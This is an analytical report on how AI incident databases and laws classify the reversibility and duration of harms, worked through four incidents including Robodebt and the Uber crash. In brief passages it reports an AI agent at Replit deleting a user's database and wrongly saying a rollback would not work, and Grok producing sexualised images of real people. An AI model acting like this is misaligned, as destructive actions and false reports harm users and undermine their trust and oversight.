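| Date of first known occurrence | A date | When people felt the harm, and when it ended |
| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster | Whether anyone can repair the harm |
| Quantification of harm | Economic losses, deaths, injuries, people affected or compensation | Whether anyone recovered the losses |
| Action taken | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation | Whether the action worked |

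The benefits agency could select "compensation" and "remediation" for the false debt whether it had refunded the full £3,000 or sent the man £50 and an apology.

Severity and harm type are two of the seven mandatory criteria, but together they don't reliably show whether a disruption was reversible. A reporter would select "serious incident" and "critical infrastructure" for a one-hour power cut that killed a patient, and a strict reader of the OECD's definitions might infer from those selections that the disruption was irreversible.

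The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) had 27 criteria when Perset and colleagues described it in March 2025. Their summary of the criteria lists the type of harm, the people affected, the industry and the date, but not reversibility or duration. AIM's severity categories include hazard, injury and death and mostly concern physical harm, so a reader can tell that a death is permanent but not whether an injury healed. Perset and colleagues want AIM to adopt the 29 criteria, but it would still have no field for reversibility.

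### The AI Incident Database and its taxonomies

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses, and hosts several taxonomies for classifying them. Two come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

CSET's first taxonomy in the AI Incident Database defines "negligible" harm as minor inconvenience or expense that is "easily remedied". The next three levels, minor, moderate and severe, depend on injuries, deaths and damage to property or society, not on whether the harm can be repaired. These levels also include harm that nearly happened, so an incident in which a car kills a pedestrian and one in which it narrowly misses a pedestrian can both count as "severe", although the near miss caused no injury to recover from.

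The later version, CSETv1, has 70 criteria. Perset and colleagues' summary of them covers the AI system, sector, location, dates and types of harm, but does not mention reversibility. Annotators assess tangible harm, which CSET defines as observable, verifiable and definitive, and answer questions on topics such as access to public services. One question gives voting as an example, so an annotator could record that the identity-checking system kept someone from voting. The answer would be the same whether that person never voted or returned an hour later with another document and voted.

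*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that CSET's framework also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The distinction is useful for near misses, but it does not show how long a harm lasted or whether anyone repaired it.

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the database's editors and their collaborators, which found CSET annotations for only 214 of more than 750 incidents. Another taxonomy, which classifies the goals, methods and failures of AI systems, covered 188. Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy has yet been applied to the whole database, so adding a field for reversibility would not by itself produce much data.

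Researchers sometimes use an existing field as a proxy for one they lack. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used a field called "NatSec Overall Impact" to weight self-driving vehicle incidents by severity, but the field captured regulatory or societal impact more than physical harm. Using a severity field to estimate permanence would create a similar problem.

### Mandatory reporting and AIAAIC

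In 2025, CSET published a proposal by Dixon and Frase for the contents of mandatory incident reports. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, a report would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Reversibility is not a separate component, though it could come under the nature or severity of the harm. A company could therefore follow the template without reporting whether the harm was permanent.

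The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository introduces timing earlier, in its definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or may cause harm. A strict reader might exclude the false debt because the agency deducted the money gradually, although the original miscalculation was arguably sudden. If editors applied "sudden" strictly, the repository would miss many slow harms and be a poor source for comparing how often fast and slow harms can be reversed.

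According to research cited by Gomez and colleagues, AIAAIC also lacks fields for the people affected. This makes recovery harder to record, since an entry marked "restored" might refer to the company's software, its customers or both.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. The tracker therefore largely avoids the shortage of human annotations.

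The tracker rates harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it now rates 13 categories of harm this way. The original ten draw on CSET's work, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (harm to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, published detailed descriptors for the original ten categories when it asked experts to forecast harm from AI. It based them on work by CSET and Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker's classification tool, although the tracker's own wording may differ. Four of the categories show how the levels work:

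| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor, reversible damage |
| 2: Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Mostly reversible to partially reversible damage |
| 3: Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Long-term effects to ecosystem-level damage |
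| 4: Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Ecosystem collapse to irreversible habitat damage |
| 5: Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy | Continental devastation to global ecological collapse |

Gomez and colleagues summarise the scale differently. In their version, minor harm is "easily remediated", severe harm is potentially lasting, and catastrophic harm is potentially irreversible. That roughly fits the environmental column, although irreversible damage already appears there at Level 4 and the wording at Level 3 switches from reversibility to duration. It doesn't fit the other columns in the table. (A few descriptors elsewhere hint at permanence, such as "authoritarian lock-in" at Level 5 for democratic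 norms.)

The levels in MIT FutureTech's descriptors mostly measure how much harm occurred and how many people it affected, so readers can't use them to find permanent harms. An injury that leaves someone permanently paralysed can be Level 2, because nobody died. A theft of $1.2 billion from an investment fund is Level 4, even though the police returned the money. A case in which strangers copied 40 patients' therapy notes is also Level 2.

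Gomez and colleagues mention death at Level 5, but MIT FutureTech's version places one death at Level 3, below the level at which their triage method escalates an incident for severity alone. The financial descriptors also leave a gap between Levels 4 and 5, where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

Even the environmental wording provides little information in practice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, from an older version of the tracker, reports that only one incident had scored above Level 1 for direct environmental damage. Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a Level 1 score is not evidence that reversible damage occurred.

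Researchers who download the data get more detail about causes than about recovery. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export with 30 severity ratings for each incident. The ratings cover ten types of harm, with one rating each for direct harm, indirect harm, and severity inferred from the available information. The export covers 1,498 incidents, with 44,940 ratings in total. The study also describes fields for the people harmed and the kind of risk, but none for reversibility or duration.

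### How reliable the ratings are

Mylius (2025) describes the original version of his tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. It used one request to a language model to summarize the incident and identify the harms, and a second to rate the severity of those harms. The second request used only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision and rated its confidence in the analysis.

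Mylius checked a selection of the results and estimated that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. A few ratings differed by much more than two levels, and Mylius called the investigation preliminary. Gomez and colleagues report the estimate as a 20% disagreement rate, which makes it sound more exact than it was.

Levels 2 and 3 for financial loss each cover a hundredfold range, so an error of one level could put a $50,000 loss in the same level as a $5 million loss.

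The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. The initiative still says on its main page, which may be out of date, that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The comparison with experts is hard to interpret without a figure, because two experts who often disagree would set a low standard.

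These checks concern severity, so they don't establish how well a model would judge reversibility. It would probably do worse, because reversibility usually depends on the wording of reports, and Mylius found more disagreement in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. When Sufi reviewed labels for agents' actions, agreement was much lower for partly recoverable actions than for those at either end of the scale.

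### Ranking types of harm by irreversibility

Incident databases can give each type of harm a fixed reversibility rank instead of judging every incident separately. Khan and Prithula's 2026 taxonomy sorts more than 66 kinds of harm into eleven categories, ranks the categories from least to most reversible, and gives a typical duration for each.

Their table seems to contain a sorting error. The note beside physical infrastructure is about data breaches and software failures, and the one beside bodily harm is about rebuilding infrastructure. The notes and durations appear to follow the order of the taxonomy's codes, while the other columns follow the irreversibility ranking. Matching each note to the category it describes gives these durations:

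| Rank | Category | Likely intended duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least reversible) | Environmental | Long |
| 2 | Physical infrastructure | Medium to long |
| 3 | Physical or medical | Short to long |
| 4 | Psychological | Medium to long |
| 5 | Reputation or identity | Medium to long |
| 6 | Social, cultural and political | Medium to long |
| 7 | Digital and technological | Short to medium |
| 8 | Legal, political and expression | Short to long |
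| 9 | Personal relationships | Short to medium |
| 10 | Economic and corporate | Short to medium |
| 11 (most reversible) | Financial or occupational | Short to medium |

After this correction, harms in the less reversible categories generally last longer. This pattern is plausible, but it is weak evidence that duration can stand in for reversibility, because Khan and Prithula support the ranks with short descriptions rather than data on how often people recover.

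The ranking is even less useful for classifying a single incident. Physical harm comes third because the category includes minor injuries that heal as well as deaths. Infrastructure comes second partly because a failure may kill people. If a faulty control system caused a bridge to collapse, a database that used these ranks could treat the loss of the bridge as less reversible than the deaths of the people on it, even though engineers could rebuild the bridge.

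Khan and Prithula's comparison of eleven ethical theories gives a better reason to record reversibility. They conclude that it matters greatly to utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, but is secondary for deontologists, who judge whether an action violates a duty. Natural law theorists largely disregard it. If a database raised the severity of every irreversible harm, its ratings would favor the utilitarian view. Recording reversibility in a separate field would let utilitarians give permanent harms more weight while deontologists used the severity rating unchanged.

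### Entries that nobody updates

A harm can be repaired long after an editor has written the entry. AIM is particularly likely to miss a later repair because, as Gomez and colleagues explain, it collects articles about an event for only four days. It will probably treat an article published after that as a separate event. If a newspaper reported the false debt in the first year and the refund in the fourth, AIM might list them as two unrelated incidents, neither of which covers the case from beginning to end.

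Editors of the AI Incident Database usually write their entries some time after an incident, so they are more likely to include a quick repair, though they could still miss a refund. An early entry can also understate the harm. A report on a leaked psychiatric record might correctly state that the clinic has fixed its chatbot, but the patient could lose a job offer over the leak two years later.

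Missing updates can also distort comparisons between types of harm. Suppose a database has 100 entries about medical record leaks that nobody can undo and 100 about false debts. Agencies eventually refund 80 of the debts, but editors add the refund to only 20 entries. The database would then show 20 more reversals for false debts than for leaks, when the actual difference is 80.

| | Actually unrepaired | Unrepaired according to the database |
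|---|---|---|
| False debts | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Leaked medical records | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

If editors miss refunds, an analyst would wrongly conclude that false debts are almost as hard to repair as leaks. Collecting more entries would not correct this if editors kept missing the same proportion of refunds. The analyst needs to know which entries someone has checked for repairs and when, because an entry that mentions no repair could mean that the repair failed, nobody attempted it, or nobody checked.

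The way databases group incidents makes updates even harder. The AI Incident Database usually records one incident for each distinct failure and lists notable individual cases as variants. If one fault created false debts for 10,000 people and the agency had refunded 7,000 of them, editors would need to enter both numbers, because neither "repaired" nor "unrepaired" would be correct.

### Fields that keep timing and recovery apart

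Editors could avoid most of these problems by recording each harm separately and using different fields for its timing, its reversibility and any repair. Suppose the man with the false debt also lost his flat in the second year. His entry might look like this in the fifth year:

| Field | Money taken | Flat lost |
|---|---|---|
| When did he first feel the harm? | First deduction, year one | Eviction, year two |
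| When did someone first notice it? | He did at once, the agency in year four | He did at once, the agency in year four |
| When did it end? | Refund, year four | Continuing |
| Can anyone restore his earlier position, and by when? | Yes, at any time | No, other tenants live there |
| Has anyone done so? | Yes, in full | No |
| What compensation has he received? | £240 in interest | £2,000 for moving costs |
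| What harm remains? | Four years with less money | Loss of his home |
| What is the evidence, and when did an editor last check it? | Tribunal decision, May of year five | Tribunal decision, May of year five |

Whether a harmed person's position can be restored is separate from whether it has been. The Canadian claimant whom the insurance model overlooked could receive the payments she is owed at any time, but she might never get them. If the database had only one field for reversibility and repair, an editor would have to label her loss either reversible or unrepaired, even though both are true.

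The database should record compensation in a separate field so that nobody counts the £2,000 as the return of the flat. The question about the earlier position should also allow "partly", "unknown" and, for near misses, "not applicable". A blank field should never count as "reversible".

Eight more fields may be too many for editors who can't complete the existing ones. The OECD made only seven of its 29 criteria mandatory to keep reporting simple. A smaller change would be to require only the fields that record whether anyone has restored the earlier position and when someone last checked. The OECD could place both beside its existing criterion for action taken. Editors could complete the other six only for serious incidents and check those incidents again after a year.

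A language model could help with older entries, since Mylius designed his tool partly so that researchers could apply new taxonomies to already classified incidents. But a model can't find a refund that no report mentions, so it should answer "unknown" when the information is missing. Editors should mark the model's inferences so that readers don't mistake them for confirmed repairs.

The AI Incident Database could add these fields without replacing anything, because it already hosts several taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several can be useful when people use them to answer different questions. An editor could therefore keep the MIT severity rating for the stolen fund at Level 4 and record separately that the investors got their money back.

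## Four incidents classified under each scheme

Invented cases like the stolen fund help find gaps in a scheme, but a real incident often does several kinds of harm at once, some of which take years to come to light. Four real incidents cover most combinations of how suddenly harm happens and how far it can be repaired. The Replit deletion was sudden, and a rollback recovered the data. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, a sudden and permanent harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed false debts for years, and the government has since cancelled or refunded the debts but cannot undo the other harm. Around the start of 2026, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, which accumulated over days and cannot be fully withdrawn.

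### The Uber test vehicle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

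The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, the state's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available during automated driving, which protects other pedestrians but does nothing for the woman who died. The agency does not determine legal liability, so its findings don't establish what compensation anyone owed her family.

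### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for false debts that a faulty algorithm had calculated. It stopped after a court ruled the scheme illegal (RNZ, 2025). InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) quotes a royal commission's finding that the scheme traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission's final report in 2023 linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*.

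The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. That includes A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded, A$112 million in earlier damages and a new payout of A$475 million. About three quarters of the total is restitution, which restores people's earlier financial position, and a quarter is compensation. The A$1.76 billion includes debts that people had never paid, so the government returned less than that. The Daily Aus describes the redress up to 2022 as a "$1.8 billion compensation package", although almost all of it was cancelled or refunded debt. A database editor who relied on that phrase would record compensation for what was mostly restitution.

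The A$112 million worked much like interest. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) told recipients that people who had repaid more and gone without their money for longer would get larger payments. The A$475 million is for the harm the scheme caused. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about twelve years after the first false debts. Anyone who had not registered by 15 May 2026 gets nothing from this settlement, even if the harm to them is lasting.

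### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit.

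The center's wider estimate was 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the center examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up to the 4.6 million that Grok had generated. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample. With so few images, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

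Other counts differ from the center's. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the center's share, but AI Forensics did not limit its count to sexualised images. Gomez and colleagues give a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, while the center's total works out to an average of more than 11,000.

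X first restricted the feature on 8 January, according to The Decoder, and tightened the restrictions after authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Engadget dates the restriction to 14 January and adds that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images afterwards. These measures reduced the number of new images. X can delete old posts but not copies that strangers have saved, and none of the counts measures how many copies there are.

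### The classifications

The answers in the table are this reference's own and assume that each rule covers the incident. In fact, Canada's levels apply to federal systems before use, the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion to kinds of risk, and SB 53 to the largest models. The Canadian row is based on how well each incident fits the descriptions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive, because assigning an actual level would require answering the whole questionnaire. The next row leaves out OpenAI's separate severity threshold, which none of the four incidents comes close to meeting. A question mark means a reasonable assessor could disagree.

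| Scheme | Replit | Uber | Robodebt | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's levels | I | IV | IV (?) | IV (?) |
| "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Passes: immediate | Passes: both | Money fails, deaths pass (?) | Passes: irremediable |
| EU serious incident | No (?) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No (?) | No (?) | No (?) | No |
| MIT severity scale | 1 (?) | 3 | 4 (?) | 3 or 4 (?) |
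| Four layers of recovery | All recoverable | All recoverable, death is not (?) | Societal layer partly lost (?) | Containment partial, copies lost (?) |

#### Canada's levels

Robodebt is at Level IV only if the official grades it by its worst effects, the suicides. Most of the people affected had a false debt for years before the government cancelled or refunded it. No level describes harm that is long-lasting but reversible, so an official who graded Robodebt by this usual outcome might choose Level III, for effects that "can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing".

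Level III also describes a Grok image that is still on X and that X could delete. Once strangers have saved the image, Level IV ("irreversible and perpetual") is more accurate. Nobody can show that an image was never copied, so Level IV is the safer classification.

#### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

Whether Robodebt counts as irremediable depends on the definition. The deaths count in the human-rights sense, because nobody can bring back the people who died. But OpenAI's wording requires the harm to be inevitable, and the whole scheme fails that criterion because the government could have stopped demanding money at any point in those three years. The Grok images meet both definitions, because no feasible measure can recall an image after people have copied it.

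Robodebt is therefore the only one of the four incidents that might fail, although it harmed hundreds of thousands of people and contributed to several deaths. The Replit deletion passes even though the rollback succeeded.

#### The EU test

The Uber death counts even though investigators mainly blamed the operator, because the Act includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Robodebt and Grok count as large-scale infringements of fundamental rights. Robodebt would also count because of the suicides, but the royal commission did not link those to the scheme until 2023, and the infringement would have required a report years earlier. The harm from Grok spread across many countries, so if it was a "widespread infringement", the provider might have had two days to report it instead of 15.

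The Replit incident is a "no" because property harm is the only category that might fit, and the rollback recovered the data. Someone could argue that losing a live business database, even for a day, is serious property harm.

The word "irreversible" doesn't affect any of these answers. It applies only to critical infrastructure, which none of the four incidents disrupted.

#### SB 53

The Uber crash is the hardest of the four to classify. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes a death, but the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have intervened, which suggests that the operator had control and didn't use it. A lawyer might reply that nobody was in control, because the car's software could not recognise a pedestrian.

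The A$1.76 billion total for Robodebt is about US$1.1 billion at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, slightly above the law's threshold. But that total includes debts nobody had paid, and the government made hundreds of thousands of separate demands, which are hard to describe as a "single incident". The law also requires something like theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, but officials chose to run this scheme.

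Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. SB 53's deception category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but Lemkin was a customer, and the agent may simply have been mistaken.

#### The MIT scale

The Level 1 rating for the Replit incident assumes that the disruption cost less than $10,000, which nobody has established. Robodebt reaches Level 4 if the assessor counts the sum before refunds. If the assessor counts the sum after refunds, the deaths would still put Robodebt at Level 3.

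In the Grok case, the privacy descriptors depend on the number of people affected, and the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is one million. Three million images could show far fewer than a million women, because users could alter many photographs of the same person. xAI, Grok's developer, holds the full data. Gomez and colleagues rate the case inconsistently. In their summary of results, they rate it at Level 3 and attribute the escalation to its spread across at least 12 jurisdictions. In their discussion of the tests, they say that it met the severity criterion, which would require Level 4.

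#### The four layers

Uber could stop its test vehicles, control them and change their software, so the crash looks recoverable at every layer. The assessment includes the death only if the assessor also follows the instruction to consider harms found under an earlier criterion. Robodebt is similar, except that lasting distrust of the welfare system might count as societal damage. For Grok, X restricted the feature but the separate app reportedly kept working, so containment was partial.

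The technical layer fits all three cases poorly. Classification at this layer depends on whether anyone can recover the system's earlier state, but the earlier state was the problem. Restoring Uber's software to its condition on the morning of the crash would have brought back a car that could not recognise the pedestrian. A better test would be whether anyone can put the system into a safe working state.

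### Changing one factor at a time

The four incidents differ in too many ways to show why the answers differ. It is more revealing to alter a single incident.

This comparison of timing covers only the money in Robodebt and assumes that the government can repay every dollar. In one hypothetical version, the government collects the money over three years. In the other, it takes the same total in one night and returns it within a week.

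To vary recoverability, take the Replit deletion on the first evening, before anyone has tried a rollback. In one version there is a complete backup, and in the other there is none. The data have been missing for the same few hours in both. (The Uber crash would not work for this test. A pedestrian who recovers fully has also suffered a less serious injury, so the gravity of the harm would change too.)

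| Scheme | Repayable money: three years or one week | Deleted data: backup or no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's levels | Changes from no matching level to Level I | Changes from Level I to Level IV |
| "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Changes from fail to pass | Same: passes |
| EU serious incident | Same: yes | Same: no |
| SB 53 | Might change | Same: no |
| MIT severity scale | Same: Level 4 | Same, unless the loss reaches $10,000 |
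| Four layers | Same: recoverable | Changes at the technical layer |

Both changes affect the classification under Canada's descriptions, but the recoverability test does not fully separate reversibility from duration, because an official who knows that there is no backup will also expect the loss to be perpetual. Without the backup, the harm on the first evening is irreversible but has so far been brief, a combination that matches no level.

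Under the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, recoverability matters only when a harm is not immediate. The missing backup therefore makes no difference, because that harm was immediate and meets the criterion either way. If the government had collected the money slowly and could never repay it, the harm would meet the criterion because it was irremediable. Timing matters for the repayable money, but not for a permanent harm. The Tempe crash would still have met the criterion if the woman had died of her injuries a month later.

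SB 53 has no criterion for speed, but timing can matter indirectly because of its "single incident" wording. A seizure of US$1.1 billion in one night is much easier to call a single incident than three years of letters. If software took the money overnight without human oversight, the developer might have to report it, even though the investors or claimants would get everything back sooner.

The EU result stays the same because Lemkin's app was not critical infrastructure. If the agent had deleted a country's only civil registry, the disruption would count only if it could not be reversed from a reliable backup. The provider would then have two days to report it.

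In the four-layer assessment, the missing backup raises D, the unrecoverable fraction, from 0 to 1 at the technical layer. The incident would still not require an international response unless the loss had consequences abroad. Gomez and colleagues also use reversibility at an earlier step, when harm is still spreading across borders but one country could contain it alone. The assessor escalates if the harm is irreversible and only sends an alert if it is reversible. The Grok incident never reached that step because confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. If investigators had confirmed harm in only one country while the images were still spreading, and that country could have stopped the spread alone, escalation would have depended on whether anyone could recall the images.

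### Confusing two properties or weighing both

A scheme confuses timing with recoverability if assessors have to infer one from the other, or if it has no place for a brief event that causes permanent harm. A scheme can weigh both without confusing them. For example, a dispatcher can send the only ambulance to a choking child before a man with a broken hip because the child is more urgent, without assuming that the hip will heal.

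By this definition, Canada's 2023 descriptions confuse reversibility with duration. In the questionnaire, officials answer separate questions about each. Adding the points together is a deliberate choice about weights, but the missed funeral shows why it is questionable. The Government of Canada's current explanation of the tool defines the levels only by score and by phrases such as "moderate impact". It mentions duration and reversibility as two of several influences, so it no longer confuses them, though they are still weighed together.

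OpenAI and Meta also chose this criterion deliberately. thezvi, who harshly criticised Meta for it, accepts part of the reasoning, agreeing that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. The criterion does not imply that fast harm is permanent, but a reader who learns only that the Replit deletion meets "instantaneous or irremediable" could easily assume that the data were permanently lost.

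The European Commission's draft guidance is harder to place because it could classify the 40-minute power cut described earlier as "irreversible", given that the transformer was destroyed. That classification would depend on how long a repair may reasonably take, and would not confuse the onset of harm with its permanence.

SB 53 and most of the MIT scale leave out both properties, which avoids confusing them. But as a result, SB 53 classifies a death in Tempe the same way as the loss of a database that Lemkin recovered.

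Khan and Prithula describe short-term harm as highly recoverable. This is a clearer case of confusion, because an assessor who followed their description would infer whether a harm can be reversed from how long it lasts.

### Whether the labels have changed real ratings or reports

None of the laws, frameworks, databases and studies used for these comparisons documents a case in which a reversibility label changed an official severity rating or affected whether an incident was reported. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most rating and reporting decisions are not public.

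Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to US securities filings by the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. In half of the cases, the filings did not mention the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident. The study labels each incident by its type of risk, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose and which organisation was responsible. It has no label for reversibility, so its data cannot show whether companies were more likely to report permanent harms.

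Canada comes closest to an official example, because each department's answer on reversibility counts towards its published score. But there is no evidence that that answer has changed any system's level.

OpenAI may have stopped tracking persuasion because the harm was not "instantaneous or irremediable", though its own explanation suggests that persuasion more likely failed the severity criterion. thezvi argues that "instantaneous or irremediable" was the only technical ground in the framework for excluding persuasion, and adds that people might be unable to stop or undo large-scale persuasion once it started. If thezvi is right about the ground for exclusion, that criterion removed a whole category of risk from OpenAI's closest scrutiny.

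Gomez and colleagues' test of the Grok case is even weaker evidence, because the spread across countries was already enough for escalation. The test was also a research exercise, and no government acted on the result.

The Robodebt payments made in 2022 under the original settlement are better evidence that the duration of a harm has changed a real outcome. Two people who had repaid the same amount could receive different sums because one had waited longer for the refund. That was a calculation of damages, though, not a rating of severity.

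Canada's assessments are probably the best place to look for an effect of reversibility. According to the Government of Canada, departments must review their published assessments on a schedule, and a project's level can change only when its department completes a new assessment. A researcher could find systems for which the department changed its answer on reversibility between two assessments, then recalculate the earlier score with only that answer changed. Both assessments would have to use the same version of the questionnaire, which rules out comparisons across the June 2025 revision.
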